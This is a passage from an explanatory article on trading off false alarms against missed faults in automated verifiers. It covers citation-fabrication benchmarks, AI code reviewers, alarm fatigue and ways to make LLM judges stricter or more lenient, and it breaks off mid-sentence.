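Suppose a verifier checks *N* outputs. With a base rate of faults *b*, a false acceptance rate *a* and a false rejection rate *r*, it flags b(1 − a)N faulty outputs and (1 − b)rN correct ones. The formula for flag precision given earlier divides the first number by the sum of the two. Dividing the first number by the second instead gives the ratio of right flags to mistaken ones, which is easier to work with:

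right flags / mistaken flags = [b / (1 − b)] × [(1 − a) / r]

Before the check, the odds that an output is faulty are b / (1 − b), and a flag multiplies those odds by (1 − a) / r. The base rate therefore changes every verifier's flag precision, but never which of two verifiers has the higher precision.

If 2% of outputs are faulty, there are 49 correct outputs for every faulty one. For half its flags to be right, a verifier must therefore be 49 times as likely to flag a faulty output as a correct one. Even if it catches every fault, it must flag no more than about 2% of correct outputs.

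### Checking references for fabrications

Language models sometimes invent references, and some of these get past peer review. GPTZero, which makes AI detectors, audited the 4,841 papers that the machine-learning conference NeurIPS accepted in 2025 and found fabricated citations in 53 of them. Conferences have started to screen submissions automatically, and *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) provides a benchmark for comparing verifiers that could do this screening.

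HALLMARK contains 2,526 references in BibTeX, a common format for bibliographies. Of these, 1,036 are valid records of real papers. The others each have one of 14 kinds of fault, such as an identifier that leads nowhere, a real paper with the wrong authors, or a plausible paper that does not exist. Most of the faulty entries are synthetic, but 108 come from real incidents.

Kim and colleagues tested thirteen independent verifiers. One only looks up a reference's DOI, its permanent identifier, and the other twelve are language models that judge each reference from memory. The study also covers models with access to bibliographic databases, and bibtex-updater, a rule-based checker from the same team. The table applies some of the error rates, measured on 1,119 of the entries, to a set of 10,000 references, 200 of which are fabricated.

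| Verifier | Flag recall | False rejection rate | Fabricated references flagged | Valid references flagged | Flag precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOI lookup | 21.8% | 4.3% | 44 | 421 | 9.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.6% | 5.0% | 95 | 490 | 16.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.6% | 15.4% | 181 | 1,509 | 10.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.6% | 16.1% | 183 | 1,578 | 10.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 83.7% | 41.1% | 167 | 4,028 | 4.0% |
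| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91.1% | 70.2% | 182 | 6,880 | 2.6% |

Claude Opus 4.7 catches 90.6% of faulty references and wrongly flags 15.4% of valid ones. On the benchmark, where 54% of the entries are faulty, about 87% of its flags are right. If only 2% were faulty, its flag precision would be 10.7%, so a reviewer would have to check about nine flags to find one fabrication. A low false rejection rate does not guarantee high flag precision. The DOI lookup wrongly flags the fewest valid references, but it catches so few fabrications that its flag precision is slightly lower than Opus 4.7's.

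The assumed 2% base rate may be too high for a conference like NeurIPS. GPTZero found fabrications in 1.1% of papers. A paper usually has dozens of references, so the share of fabricated references was probably much lower, unless the audit missed most fabrications. At a base rate of 0.5%, Opus 4.7's flag precision would be 2.9%. In a batch of suspicious papers where 30% of references are fabricated, precision would be 71.6%.

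The false rejection rates are unstable too. In May 2026, Opus 4.7 wrongly flagged 7.2% of the valid references, less than half its September rate, and Kim and colleagues attribute such differences to changes in the hosted service. If flag recall was the same in May, flag precision at a 2% base rate would have been about 20%. Rewording the prompt changed the models' false rejection rates by 10 to 37 percentage points, although the models' ranking hardly changed. Most models flagged valid papers much more often if they were published after the model's training data ended. GPT-5.1's false rejection rate rose from 41.1% to 75.9% on papers from 2024 and 2025, so a reference list full of recent work would produce more false alarms than you would expect from the table.

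The term "fabricated citation" also has no agreed definition. A real paper cited with the wrong venue is an error, but a conference may not want to treat it as a fabrication. Flags on such citations would then be false positives, even though the benchmark counts them as correct, and this can change which verifier ranks first.

### Combining databases without multiplying false alarms

Giving a language model access to databases can increase false alarms. GPT-5.1 with up to five database lookups per reference caught 96.7% of the faulty references but wrongly flagged 47.8% of the valid ones. It tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no match, although no database covers every real paper.

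To isolate this effect, Kim and colleagues looked up each reference in three databases (CrossRef, OpenAlex and arXiv) and applied three rules to the same search results. The last column shows the flag precision each rule would have at a base rate of 2%.

| Flag the reference if | Flag recall | False rejection rate | Flag precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any database lacks the paper | 83.5% | 72.9% | 2.3% |
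| Fewer than half have it | 41.7% | 20.1% | 4.1% |
| All databases lack it | 25.1% | 4.9% | 9.5% |

A flag from the "any database" rule is weak evidence of a fault, because the rule is only 1.15 times as likely to flag a faulty reference as a valid one. Flags from the "all databases" rule are more informative, but the rule misses three quarters of the faulty references. Many of these have a real title but other details wrong, so a search for the title finds the real paper.

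Bibtex-updater compares details of each reference with the database record. It caught 82.0% of faulty references and wrongly flagged 5.1% of valid ones. If 2% of references are faulty, those rates give a precision of 24.8%.

The comparison of rules used a simple title match instead of a model's judgment, so the exact rates would differ in a real system. It also left out a fourth database, Semantic Scholar, because its service was returning errors. A verifier that treats a failed search as "no such paper" would raise many false alarms during such an outage.

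The best results came from a two-stage cascade. Bibtex-updater classified 882 of the 1,119 references and passed the 237 uncertain ones to Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could make up to five tool calls for each. Sonnet labeled 151 as fabricated and 2 as valid, and left 84 undecided. With those 84 also flagged, the cascade caught 99.0% of faulty references and wrongly flagged 3.7% of valid ones. When Sonnet instead handled every reference, with bibtex-updater as an optional tool, it caught the same share of faulty references but wrongly flagged 43.1% of valid ones. So the order of the checks seems to matter a lot, though the two runs were months apart.

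At a 2% base rate, about 35% of the cascade's flags would be correct. On a second set of 831 references, its false rejection rate was 5.8%, which would lower that precision to about 26%. Kim and colleagues treat the cascade's results as an upper bound, because they developed its first stage alongside the benchmark and it may do worse on kinds of fault that the benchmark lacks. Even at 35% precision, about two in three flags would be mistaken, and each flag casts doubt on a named author's honesty. Kim and colleagues recommend using a flag only to start a human review.

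### Matching the verifier to the reviewers' time

Kim and colleagues recommend a verifier with a low false rejection rate and usable flag recall for a conference with few fabrications and little reviewer time. They recommend higher flag recall when fabrications are common, when a missed one would do much more harm than a false alarm, or when reviewers have time to check the extra flags.

Which verifier in the table is better depends on how many flags reviewers can check. Suppose a conference can check 600. Gemini 2.5 Pro produces 585 flags, and reviewers who check them all will find 95 fabrications. Opus 4.7 produces 1,690, and reviewers who check a random 600 of them will find about 64. Gemini is the better choice for this conference, even though it misses more than half of the fabrications. If reviewers can check more than about 890 flags, they will find more with Opus. If Opus also gave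 a usable score, reviewers could check its most suspicious flags first, and they might need to check fewer than 890 to find more than they would with Gemini.

If reviewers have time to check every flag, the verifier with the highest flag precision may be the wrong choice. Switching from Gemini to Opus finds 86 more fabrications and adds 1,105 checks, or about 13 for each additional fabrication. That is worthwhile if printing a fabricated reference is worse than doing 13 more checks. Switching from Sonnet 4.6 to GPT-5.1 with databases finds only 10 more fabrications and adds about 3,100 checks, or roughly 300 for each.

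The study lists DeepSeek-V3.2 as an option when flag recall matters most, but its own results favor Sonnet 4.6, which catches slightly more fabrications and wrongly flags less than a quarter as many valid references. For every 1,000 references, DeepSeek-V3.2 would cost an estimated $2.75 less to run. But if 2% of the references are fabricated, it would wrongly flag about 530 more valid ones, and checking those would cost far more than the savings.

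### OpenAI's code reviewer

Checking a reference is usually quick, and a conference can require it, but developers are freer to ignore comments on their code. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes an automated reviewer that OpenAI trained as part of Codex, its coding agent. The reviewer reads each pull request (a proposed change to a codebase) and comments on possible bugs. By October 2025 it was handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside OpenAI, as well as OpenAI's own.

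OpenAI gave up some flag recall for higher precision because developers bypass slow or noisy tools. It made the opposite choice for checks used in training, where no developer has to read the false alarms. Some of the deployed reviewer's improvement required no trade-off. When OpenAI let GPT-5 read the whole repository and run code, the model caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms.

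Trębacz and colleagues give a formula for the expected benefit of a comment. Let *p* be the probability that the comment is correct, *S* the cost saved if it is, *V* the cost of checking it, and *F* the damage done by a false alarm. The comment is worth posting if

p × S − V − (1 − p) × F > 0

Collecting the terms in *p* gives p × (S + F) > V + F, so the break-even probability is

p = (V + F) / (S + F)

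This applies the earlier threshold formula to flags and explicitly counts the time spent checking. Suppose checking a comment takes 10 minutes and a false alarm does harm equivalent to losing another 20 minutes, for example by making the developer less attentive to later comments.

| What a correct comment would prevent | Saving | Post the comment if the chance that it is correct exceeds |
|---|---|---|
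| An outage | 50 hours | 1% |
| An ordinary bug | 2 hours | 21% |
| A small inconvenience | 15 minutes | 86% |
| A typo in a private notebook | 5 minutes | Never worth posting |

The last row has no break-even point because checking the comment costs more than leaving the typo in. Trębacz and colleagues likewise say that stylistic comments can do more harm than good, even when they are correct.

The formula does not justify requiring high flag precision for every kind of fault. With these values, a reviewer should report a possible outage even if the report is probably wrong. Requiring a 50% chance of being right would make sense only if one false alarm did nearly 50 hours' worth of damage. The case for high precision is strongest for minor faults, and it depends heavily on how much a false alarm damages people's trust in the tool.

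### Code changes as a measure of precision

OpenAI reports that authors changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. The reviewer's flag precision could be higher or lower than that.

Some developers change their code in response to incorrect review comments. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers at a large software company. One said that people had introduced problems by following AI comments that looked sensible but made no sense. Developers at OpenAI often use Codex to make the changes, which may make it even easier to accept a comment without checking it.

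Some developers leave the code unchanged even when the reviewer's comment is right. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) studied 54,713 comments by AI reviewers in open-source projects and examined 470 discussions of comments not marked as resolved. In 114 of them the developer had accepted the comment, and in 25 the developer had postponed the change. The comment was clearly incorrect in only 67. In another 112, the developer defended the existing code as a deliberate choice, which may mean that the reviewer was wrong or just that it lacked context. Only 7% of unresolved comments had any reply, so the reasons for the others are unknown.

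Whether a developer acts on a comment also depends on how easy the change is. Cynthia and colleagues found that the best predictor of a comment being resolved was whether it included replacement code. Developers resolved 72.9% of comments by GitHub's Copilot, 67.2% by Cursor and 54.8% by Codex. This does not show that Copilot was the most precise, because a fifth of its resolved comments were about documentation, which is often easy to change, while nearly nine in ten of Codex's were about functional defects.

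Even a genuine attempt at a fix may fail. Alenezi (2026), in *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution*, tested a common shortcut that treats a problem as solved once the commented line changes. In artificial revision histories, the shortcut marked 72.9% of the remaining problems as solved. The histories deliberately included partial repairs and recurring faults, so the error rate in ordinary projects may be quite different.

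Correct comments are also hard to identify by other means. Trębacz, in a talk also called *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, said that even experienced engineers struggled to judge comments on code they did not maintain. She had also dismissed several comments on her own code, then found after an hour's work that Codex was right. A developer with less time would probably have counted those comments as false alarms.

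Some companies track correctness and usefulness separately. ByteDance measured a peak precision of 75.0% for its reviewer (*BitsAI-CR*, 2025) and separately recorded how often people modified the flagged lines. It removed rules whose comments were correct but rarely led to a change. *The Verification Stack* (Wang and Smith, 2026) instead defines precision as the share of its review bot's suggestions that developers incorporate. It counts a review with no suggestions as perfectly precise, so a bot that never commented would have perfect precision.

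Differences in the base rate of faults make it hard to compare flag precision between groups of code. Authors acted on 46% of the comments on pull requests written entirely by Codex and 53% of those on human-written ones. The reviewer may be worse at judging Codex's code, or Codex's code may have fewer faults, which would lower flag precision even if the reviewer's two error rates were the same for both groups.

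### Whether false alarms make people ignore flags

OpenAI's argument depends on people paying less attention to a verifier that is often wrong, a problem known as *alarm fatigue*. If a lenient reviewer flags 90% of faults but developers read only 40% of its comments, it leads them to 36% of the faults. If a more selective reviewer flags 60% and developers read 80% of its comments, it leads them to 48%. Giving up a third of the flag recall is worthwhile here because attention doubles. If attention rose only to 50%, the selective reviewer would lead developers to 30% of the faults and be the worse choice.

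There is good evidence that developers ignore many automated comments. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025) found that developers addressed between 0.9% and 19.2% of comments from AI review tools on GitHub, compared with 60% of comments from people. A study cited in *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026) found that developers in 30 open-source Java projects never addressed 56% of the warnings from older tools that search code for security faults without running it. False alarms may not be the only reason, since developers dismissed more warnings from tools whose explanations were complicated or hard to act on.

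The most recent evidence comes from Newman and colleagues, who surveyed 2,590 developers in July and August 2026. Of these, 45% said that code authors failed to engage with AI comments at least half the time. One interviewee said the first version of a review bot had been "super noisy and so people are going to ignore it", which suggests that people can keep ignoring a bot even after it becomes less noisy. Another had let an AI reviewer post comments automatically, then made it private after colleagues complained.

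Other results from the survey don't fit OpenAI's argument so well. Only 4% of developers said they mostly ignored AI comments, while 89% said they checked whether the comments were valid. More developers reported frequent missed issues (54%) than frequent nitpicking (42%) or inaccurate comments (35%). These figures show how often developers notice each problem, but don't measure the harm it does. The toolmakers may also have reduced false alarms already. Still, at this company, making flags even more precise may now matter less than finding more faults.

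Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes a system designed to avoid noise. A simple prompt, the company's first attempt, produced vague suggestions and imaginary syntax errors. Cloudflare then gave each specialist reviewer a list of things to leave out, such as theoretical risks that need unlikely conditions. In its first month, the new system averaged about 1.2 findings per review, and engineers overrode it on 0.6% of merge requests (pull requests). The low override rate is weak evidence of precision, because engineers need an override only when the system blocks a change, and it usually approves.

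Some evidence for alarm fatigue is weaker than it looks. In *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026) report that projects merged 45% of pull requests reviewed only by bots and 68% of those reviewed only by people. They partly blame noisy comments, because a keyword search found few serious issues in most of the 98 abandoned pull requests that only bots had reviewed. But they did not run the same search on the merged pull requests, where the comments may have been just as noisy. The gap in merge rates may also arise because people choose to review the more promising changes.

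An experiment at Meta gives better evidence about the time checking takes. According to *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025), the company showed human reviewers AI-written fixes for the problems they had raised. Reviews took longer because the reviewers felt responsible for checking the fixes. Meta withdrew the feature and later collapsed the fixes by default for reviewers, and the slowdown did not recur. Flags can therefore slow people down even when nobody ignores them, because checking them takes time.

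Research on other automation gives OpenAI's argument moderate support. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) notes that false alarms have often harmed people's performance and trust more than misses have. However, most of those studies used difficult detection tasks, and one that compared obvious misses with obvious false alarms found similar effects on trust. In code review, developers see false alarms immediately but may never learn about misses, so a fall in trust could be misleading about which error does more damage.

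A more direct test would vary only the share of false alarms and count the real faults that developers fix. OpenAI's choice seems reasonable for comments that people are free to ignore, but without such a test, the best balance between precision and recall remains uncertain.

### Faults that nobody flags

A verifier that flags less also misses more faults. These misses matter less if people still look carefully at what the verifier accepts.

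Suppose that 200 of 1,000 code changes are faulty and that human reviewers working alone would catch half of the faults, missing 100. A verifier flags 60% of the faults, and the reviewers confirm all of these. If they review the unflagged changes as carefully as before, they catch half of the remaining faults and miss 40. If they check only the flagged changes, they miss 80. If the verifier flags only 40% of the faults and the reviewers still check only the flagged changes, they miss 120, which is more than they would miss without a verifier.

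A verifier that replaces human attention therefore needs higher flag recall than people achieve by themselves. A developer who gives up recall to raise flag precision could lose that advantage without noticing, because a larger share of the flags would be correct.

Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance on AI review "a serious risk" because teams may treat a clean review as a guarantee of safety. In the talk, Trębacz said that OpenAI had already started to see people depend on the reviewer in this way. OpenAI has also seen fewer merged changes that later needed bug fixes, so reliance does not seem to have cancelled out the benefit so far. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 46% of developers worried at least half the time that their own review was insufficient after relying on AI, but the number of faults they missed is unknown.

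Language models can make the same mistake when they check another tool's results. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) studied models that searched code for vulnerabilities using reports from a static-analysis tool. When a report falsely flagged a safeguard as missing, the models usually looked for the safeguard and found it. When a report falsely labeled an operation as safe, they tended to accept it. The study suggests that an alarm directs a model to something it can check, while an assurance leads it to stop checking, although the study did not test this explanation separately. If human reviewers behave similarly, they will often correct false alarms but not false assurances.

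### The case for high flag recall

Berry (2026), in *Who's Afraid of the Big Bad Imprecision?*, argues that developers worry too much about low precision in tools for certain critical tasks, such as finding defects in the documents for a safety-critical system or working out which regulations apply to it. People have to do these tasks as completely as possible, and without a tool they would have to read everything.

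For such tasks, Berry argues, the important quantity is the share of the input that people still have to check. Call it *s*. Among *N* items, the number of faults flagged is b × flag recall × N. It is also s × flag precision × N, since *sN* items are flagged. Setting the two equal gives

s = b × flag recall / flag precision

Suppose that 10% of items are faulty. One tool has a flag recall of 100% and a flag precision of 50%, and another has 90% and 70%. The second has the higher F1 score, 0.79 against 0.67. People must check 20% of the items with the first tool and 12.9% with the second. In a set of 1,000 items, the first tool requires about 71 more checks and finds the 10 faults the second misses. That is roughly 7 extra checks for each additional fault found, which is worthwhile for a critical system.

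When faults are rarer, reviewers can tolerate lower precision. If 1% of items are faulty and reviewers are willing to check 20% of all items, a tool that catches every fault needs a precision of only 5%. Berry cites an older study in which a tool had to find the true links between two sets of software requirements. The tool found all of them with a precision of only 10.1%, and reviewers still had 57% fewer possible links to check.

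In the citation results, at a base rate of 2%, nearly nine in ten of Opus 4.7's flags are mistaken, but the flags cover only 17% of the references and include 91% of the fabrications. Checking only the flagged references would save a great deal of work for someone who would otherwise check them all. The saving grows if a flag is quicker to check than an ordinary reference, for instance because the tool shows the evidence next to it. If checking a flag took a fifth of the usual time, reviewing all the flags would take about 3% of the time needed for a full manual check.

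Berry's argument is much weaker when nobody would otherwise do the full check. If a conference does not normally look up every reference, checking the 1,690 flags is extra work. The argument also assumes that flags take little effort to check, which is often untrue in code review. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 28% of developers said that AI feedback was difficult or time-consuming to verify at least half the time. Berry accepts these limits and adds that people should do a critical task by hand if the tool finds fewer faults than they would.

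A single code reviewer can face both situations. Developers may reasonably ignore a doubtful comment about naming, but they should check a possible security hole even if the reviewer is probably wrong. OpenAI lets users change the balance between precision and recall through instructions for each repository or package. Cloudflare runs all of its specialist reviewers on any change to authentication or encryption files, however small. But it tells the security reviewer to report only problems that are "exploitable or concretely dangerous", so running every reviewer mainly increases the effort spent looking for faults. By the benefit formula, a less certain warning about those files could also be worth an engineer's time.

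## Ways to make a language-model verifier stricter or more lenient

Once users know which error is worse, they need to make the verifier commit it less often. With a language model, they usually do this by moving a threshold on its score, describing the desired strictness in the prompt, or running it several times and combining the verdicts. These methods mostly reduce one type of error but increase the other. Splitting an output into parts and checking each separately can sometimes reduce both.

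### Moving a score threshold

Before a language model writes "yes" or "no", it gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The developer can turn these probabilities into a score. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) adds up the probabilities of all the tokens that mean yes, does the same for no, and calculates

score = P(yes) / [P(yes) + P(no)]

If "yes" has a probability of 0.60 and "no" has 0.20, the score is 0.75. An output with a score of 0.99 would also get the verdict "yes", so a user who sees only the verdicts can't set a threshold that separates the two outputs.

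Many developers cannot get these probabilities. Seven of the nine models in *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (2026) did not expose them, and neither do most commercial services. For the two models that did, between 65% and 94% of the scores were above 0.99, and many became identical when rounded to four decimal places. A threshold cannot separate outputs with identical scores. Developers can avoid ties caused by rounding by storing the exact scores, or by rescaling the scores to spread them out without changing their order.

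*Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) found that some models gave almost all-or-nothing scores that could not support a tuned threshold, even with log-odds, which keep scores near 1 apart. It used those models at their default setting, where the answer is yes if yes is more likely than no.

A developer without token probabilities can use the share of a task's requirements that were met as a score. One method in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* lists the states that a phone must reach for a task to be complete, and by default accepts only if the phone reached all of them. Lowering the requirement to 80% of the states raised acceptance recall from 63.8% to 77.4% and cut acceptance precision from 92.3% to 85.6%. For every 100 tasks the agent actually completed, the lower requirement produces about 14 fewer false rejections and 8 more false acceptances. The stricter default is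 better only if a false acceptance costs at least 1.8 times as much as a false rejection.

### Describing the strictness in the prompt

It is easy to ask a model to be strict, but the request doesn't specify an exact level of strictness, so the user can find out how much stricter the verifier has become only by measuring its errors again.

Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, tested how well asking a model to be stricter or more lenient works. Four small models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, judged whether AI agents had behaved safely under strict and lenient versions of a safety policy. Both versions covered the same risks, but the strict one counted any violation and the lenient one counted only clear and significant violations. Switching from strict to lenient changed between 32% and 71% of verdicts, almost all from unsafe to safe. The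 researchers deliberately included many ambiguous cases, so the effect would probably be smaller on an ordinary mix of cases.

Weng and colleagues found that rewording the policy without changing its meaning also changed up to 9.1% of verdicts, beyond the changes from rerunning the same prompt. Moving the exceptions to a separate section at the front was the most disruptive edit for three of the four models. By the researchers' own figures, changing the policy's strictness had a much larger effect than these rewordings, although they describe the judges as reacting with comparable strength to meaningful and meaningless changes. The larger model GPT-5.6-sol showed no excess changes after equivalent rewordings.

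A prompt can also make a verifier stricter without mentioning strictness. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten recent models judge 600 answers to very difficult questions against reference answers. The shortest prompt only stated the task, while the longest added rules, examples and a step-by-step procedure. Accuracy hardly changed, but the share of errors that were false acceptances fell from 81.3% with the shortest prompt to 52.4% with the longest. At the average accuracy of 96.5%, a judge makes 21 errors on 600 answers. About 17 of these would be false acceptances and 4 false rejections with the shortest prompt, compared with about 11 and 10 with the longest.

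Changing the model had an even larger effect. On answers where nearly all the judges agreed, every error by GPT-5.5 was a false rejection and every error by Gemini 3.7 Flash was a false acceptance. Another Gemini model had written the answers, so Gemini 3.7 Flash may have been biased toward output from its own model family.

Weaker models can respond badly to instructions about strictness. In *SLMJury* (2026), a prompt that told Llama-3.1-8B to be lenient and give partial credit lowered its accuracy by about 10 points. The model began to accept wrong solutions whose reasoning looked plausible, so it was in effect judging plausibility instead of correctness. A strict prompt lowered Phi-4-mini's accuracy by about 12 points when the model had room for long reasoning, because it reasoned its way into rejecting correct solutions. The accuracy of the best judge, Qwen3-14B, varied by less than 0.1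 points across six such prompts. That stability is reassuring, but it may also mean that such prompts give the user little control over a good judge.

Models can overreact to stated base rates. *Represented but misread* (2026) found that prompts mainly changed how readily models answered yes, with little effect on how well they told the two kinds of text apart. When the prompt stated a base rate, five of six post-trained models (those given the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant) shifted their log-odds by 1.3 to 3.9 times as much as the stated rate justified. A user who tells a verifier that faults are rare may therefore make it far more lenient than intended.

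Earlier messages in a conversation can also make a verifier more lenient. *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* (2026) placed an earlier check and repair in the conversation before asking for a new verdict. False rejections fell in all 15 combinations of model and wording, with no detectable improvement in telling correct work from faulty work. Surprisingly, they fell further when the earlier check had reported an error. A verifier tested in fresh conversations may therefore be more lenient when it runs midway through a long session.

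### Combining repeated verdicts

If the verifier runs several times on each output, the user can choose how many acceptances the output needs. Suppose that the verifier has a false acceptance rate of *a* and a false rejection rate of *r*, and that its runs are independent, meaning that a mistake in one run does not make the same mistake more likely in another. If all *k* runs must accept, then

false acceptance rate = aᵏ

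false rejection rate = 1 − (1 − r)ᵏ

Suppose a verifier has a 30% false acceptance rate and a 5% false rejection rate, and its errors are independent across runs. Accepting an answer only if all four runs accept it lowers the false acceptance rate to 0.8% but raises the false rejection rate to 18.5%. The table shows the other possible rules.

| Rule | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate |
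|---|---|---|
| Single run | 30% | 5% |
| All 4 runs must accept | 0.8% | 18.5% |
| At least 3 of 4 | 8.4% | 1.4% |
| At least 2 of 4 | 34.8% | 0.05% |
| At least 1 of 4 | 76.0% | Below 0.001% |

Requiring three acceptances produces fewer false acceptances and fewer false rejections than a single run, because independent mistakes partly cancel out. For 800 correct and 200 wrong outputs, requiring the fourth as well rejects another 15 wrong ones but also another 137 correct ones, so it is worthwhile only if a false acceptance is more than nine times as harmful as a false rejection.

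*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* uses the terms *pessimistic voting* for rejecting an output if any run rejects it and *optimistic voting* for rejecting it only if every run does. The "any database" and "all databases" rules for checking citations are the same two extremes.

Panels of different models show the same trade-off. *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026) formed every possible panel from six models and required unanimity to accept a query. Larger panels accepted fewer wrong queries but also fewer correct ones. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) used 14 lenient judges and let any four of them veto an output. The panel still accepted 95.5% of valid outputs. It accepted 69% of invalid outputs, down from 81% under a majority vote but still high because the individual judges rarely detected faults.

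### Mistakes that verifiers share

Requiring every run to accept an output reduces false acceptances much less when the verifier accepts the same wrong outputs every time. Suppose it always accepts 10% of wrong outputs and accepts each of the others in 22% of runs. A single run then accepts about 30% of wrong outputs. Four unanimous runs accept 10.2%, compared with 0.8% if errors were independent across runs, and adding more runs can't bring the rate below 10%.

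In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) tested eight language-model judges on MATH-500 and found that a third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the judges. The judges accepted 50.7% of wrong answers on average, so if their mistakes had been independent, at most about 15% of wrong answers would have been accepted by that many. The answers came from Llama-3.1-70B, a 2024 model, and the overlap in judges' mistakes may be larger or smaller with newer generators and judges.

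Using models from different companies does not solve the problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. The *effective number of votes* estimates how many independent judges would provide as much information as the panel:

effective votes = k / [1 + (k − 1)φ]

Here *k* is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. Nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 are worth 2.18 votes. Even an unlimited number of judges with that correlation would be worth only 1/0.391, or about 2.6 votes.

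All nine judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items, and 90.9% of these unanimous verdicts were right. Independent judges of the same quality would have been right more than 99.9% of the time. On a second dataset, the panel's majority verdict was right 77.7% of the time, while its best single judge was right 84.2% of the time.

Kohli treated the majority view of 100 human annotators as correct and included many items on which they disagreed. Some of the shared "errors" may therefore be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But the panel was also equivalent to only about two votes on a separate test in which judges chose the better of two responses, so ambiguity probably isn't the whole explanation.

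Shared mistakes have one benefit for a user who requires every run to accept an output. If the verifier keeps rejecting the same correct outputs, extra runs add fewer false rejections than the formula predicts.

### When a majority vote lowers acceptance precision

A majority vote amplifies the verdict that most runs would give. A wrong output that 60% of runs accept passes a nine-run majority vote 73% of the time, while one that 40% accept passes only 27% of the time. The same applies to correct outputs, so the effect on precision depends on whether correct or wrong outputs gain more from the vote.

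Let T₁ and F₁ be the shares of correct and wrong outputs that a single run accepts, and let Tₖ and Fₖ be the shares that a majority of *k* runs accepts. For a given base rate, acceptance precision depends only on the ratio of Fₖ to Tₖ. Iyengar concludes that a majority vote lowers precision exactly when

Fₖ / F₁ > Tₖ / T₁

The vote lowers precision only if it increases false acceptances by a larger factor than correct ones. If the false acceptance rate rises from 20% to 22% while acceptance recall rises from 60% to 75%, precision still improves.

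On MATH-500, replacing one verdict from Iyengar's judges with a majority of nine raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%, or by about 5%, and the acceptance of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, or by about 3%. Because acceptance of wrong answers rose proportionally more, precision would fall from 64.7% to 64.1% if half of all answers were wrong. The average precision across individual problems barely changed, so the practical objection to the eight extra verdicts is that they cost money without improving precision. The vote did help on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, where it cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised the acceptance of correct ones by 7%.

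Given these opposite results, a developer cannot assume that more votes will help. A small set of outputs with known answers is enough to estimate the four shares in the condition. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* uses the same quantities in a formula for how often repeated sampling ends with a correct answer.

Majority voting can make overly strict verifiers even stricter. If three independent verifiers each accept only a third of correct outputs, their majority accepts about a quarter. In *Aggregating LLM-Based Weak Verifiers for Spatial Layout Generation* (2026), majority voting was the worst or second-worst way to combine verdicts on four tasks where average acceptance recall was below 33%.

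### Rejecting a proof if any check finds an error

Most runs of a verifier may miss a single subtle error in a long proof. If each independent run has a 30% chance of finding the error, a majority of five runs will find it only 16% of the time, but at least one of the five will find it 83% of the time. This is the argument for *pessimistic verification*, which rejects a proof as soon as any check reports an error.

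In *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) compared three versions of the method, which they first released in November 2025. The simple version checks the whole proof several times. The vertical version divides the proof into short chunks and asks the model to focus on one at a time. The progressive version checks the whole proof, then its halves, then its quarters, and stops when it finds an error. It therefore finds obvious errors with little computation and inspects in detail only the proofs that pass the early checks.

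The progressive version was the most efficient, while majority voting made almost no difference. With up to seven checks per proof, the method lowered GPT-5-mini's false acceptance rate on IMO-GradingBench, a set of 1,000 human-graded solutions to olympiad-level problems, from about 34% to 18%, and raised its false rejection rate from 8% to 15%. Seven independent checks of the whole proof, each with the original error rates, would have accepted almost no faulty proofs and rejected about 45% of the correct ones. The comparison is rough because most of the seven checks covered only part of a proof, but both error rates changed far less than they would have if the checks were independent.

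Some of the measured harm was not real. Huang and colleagues reviewed a sample of proofs that the benchmark labeled correct and the verifier rejected:

| Verifier | Rejections reviewed | Critical error found | Minor error found | Objection was nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 20 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 20 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 20 | 1 | 1 | 18 |

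In 27 of the 50 rejections reviewed across the three stronger models, the model had found a critical error that the human graders had missed, though this was not true of a majority of GPT-5's rejections. In another 15 cases the error was minor, and whether to reject the proof depends on how strict the user wants to be. If the 20 cases for GPT-5-mini were typical, its actual false rejection rate was nearer 8% than 15%. The review was small, and the method's developers did it themselves, so independent graders might have classified some cases differently.

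A pessimistic rule, which requires unanimity, is a bad idea when the verifier's objections are often nonsense, because a single objection is enough to reject a proof. Almost all of Qwen3-30B-A3B's objections to supposedly correct proofs were nonsense. A developer should read some of the verifier's objections before requiring unanimity.

### Pseudo-Formalization

A proof checker such as Lean can check each part of a proof separately because every part states exactly what it assumes and what it establishes. Most proofs are not in that form, and translating research mathematics into Lean can take a great deal of work. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, keep the division into parts but leave the mathematics in ordinary language. Their method has four steps:

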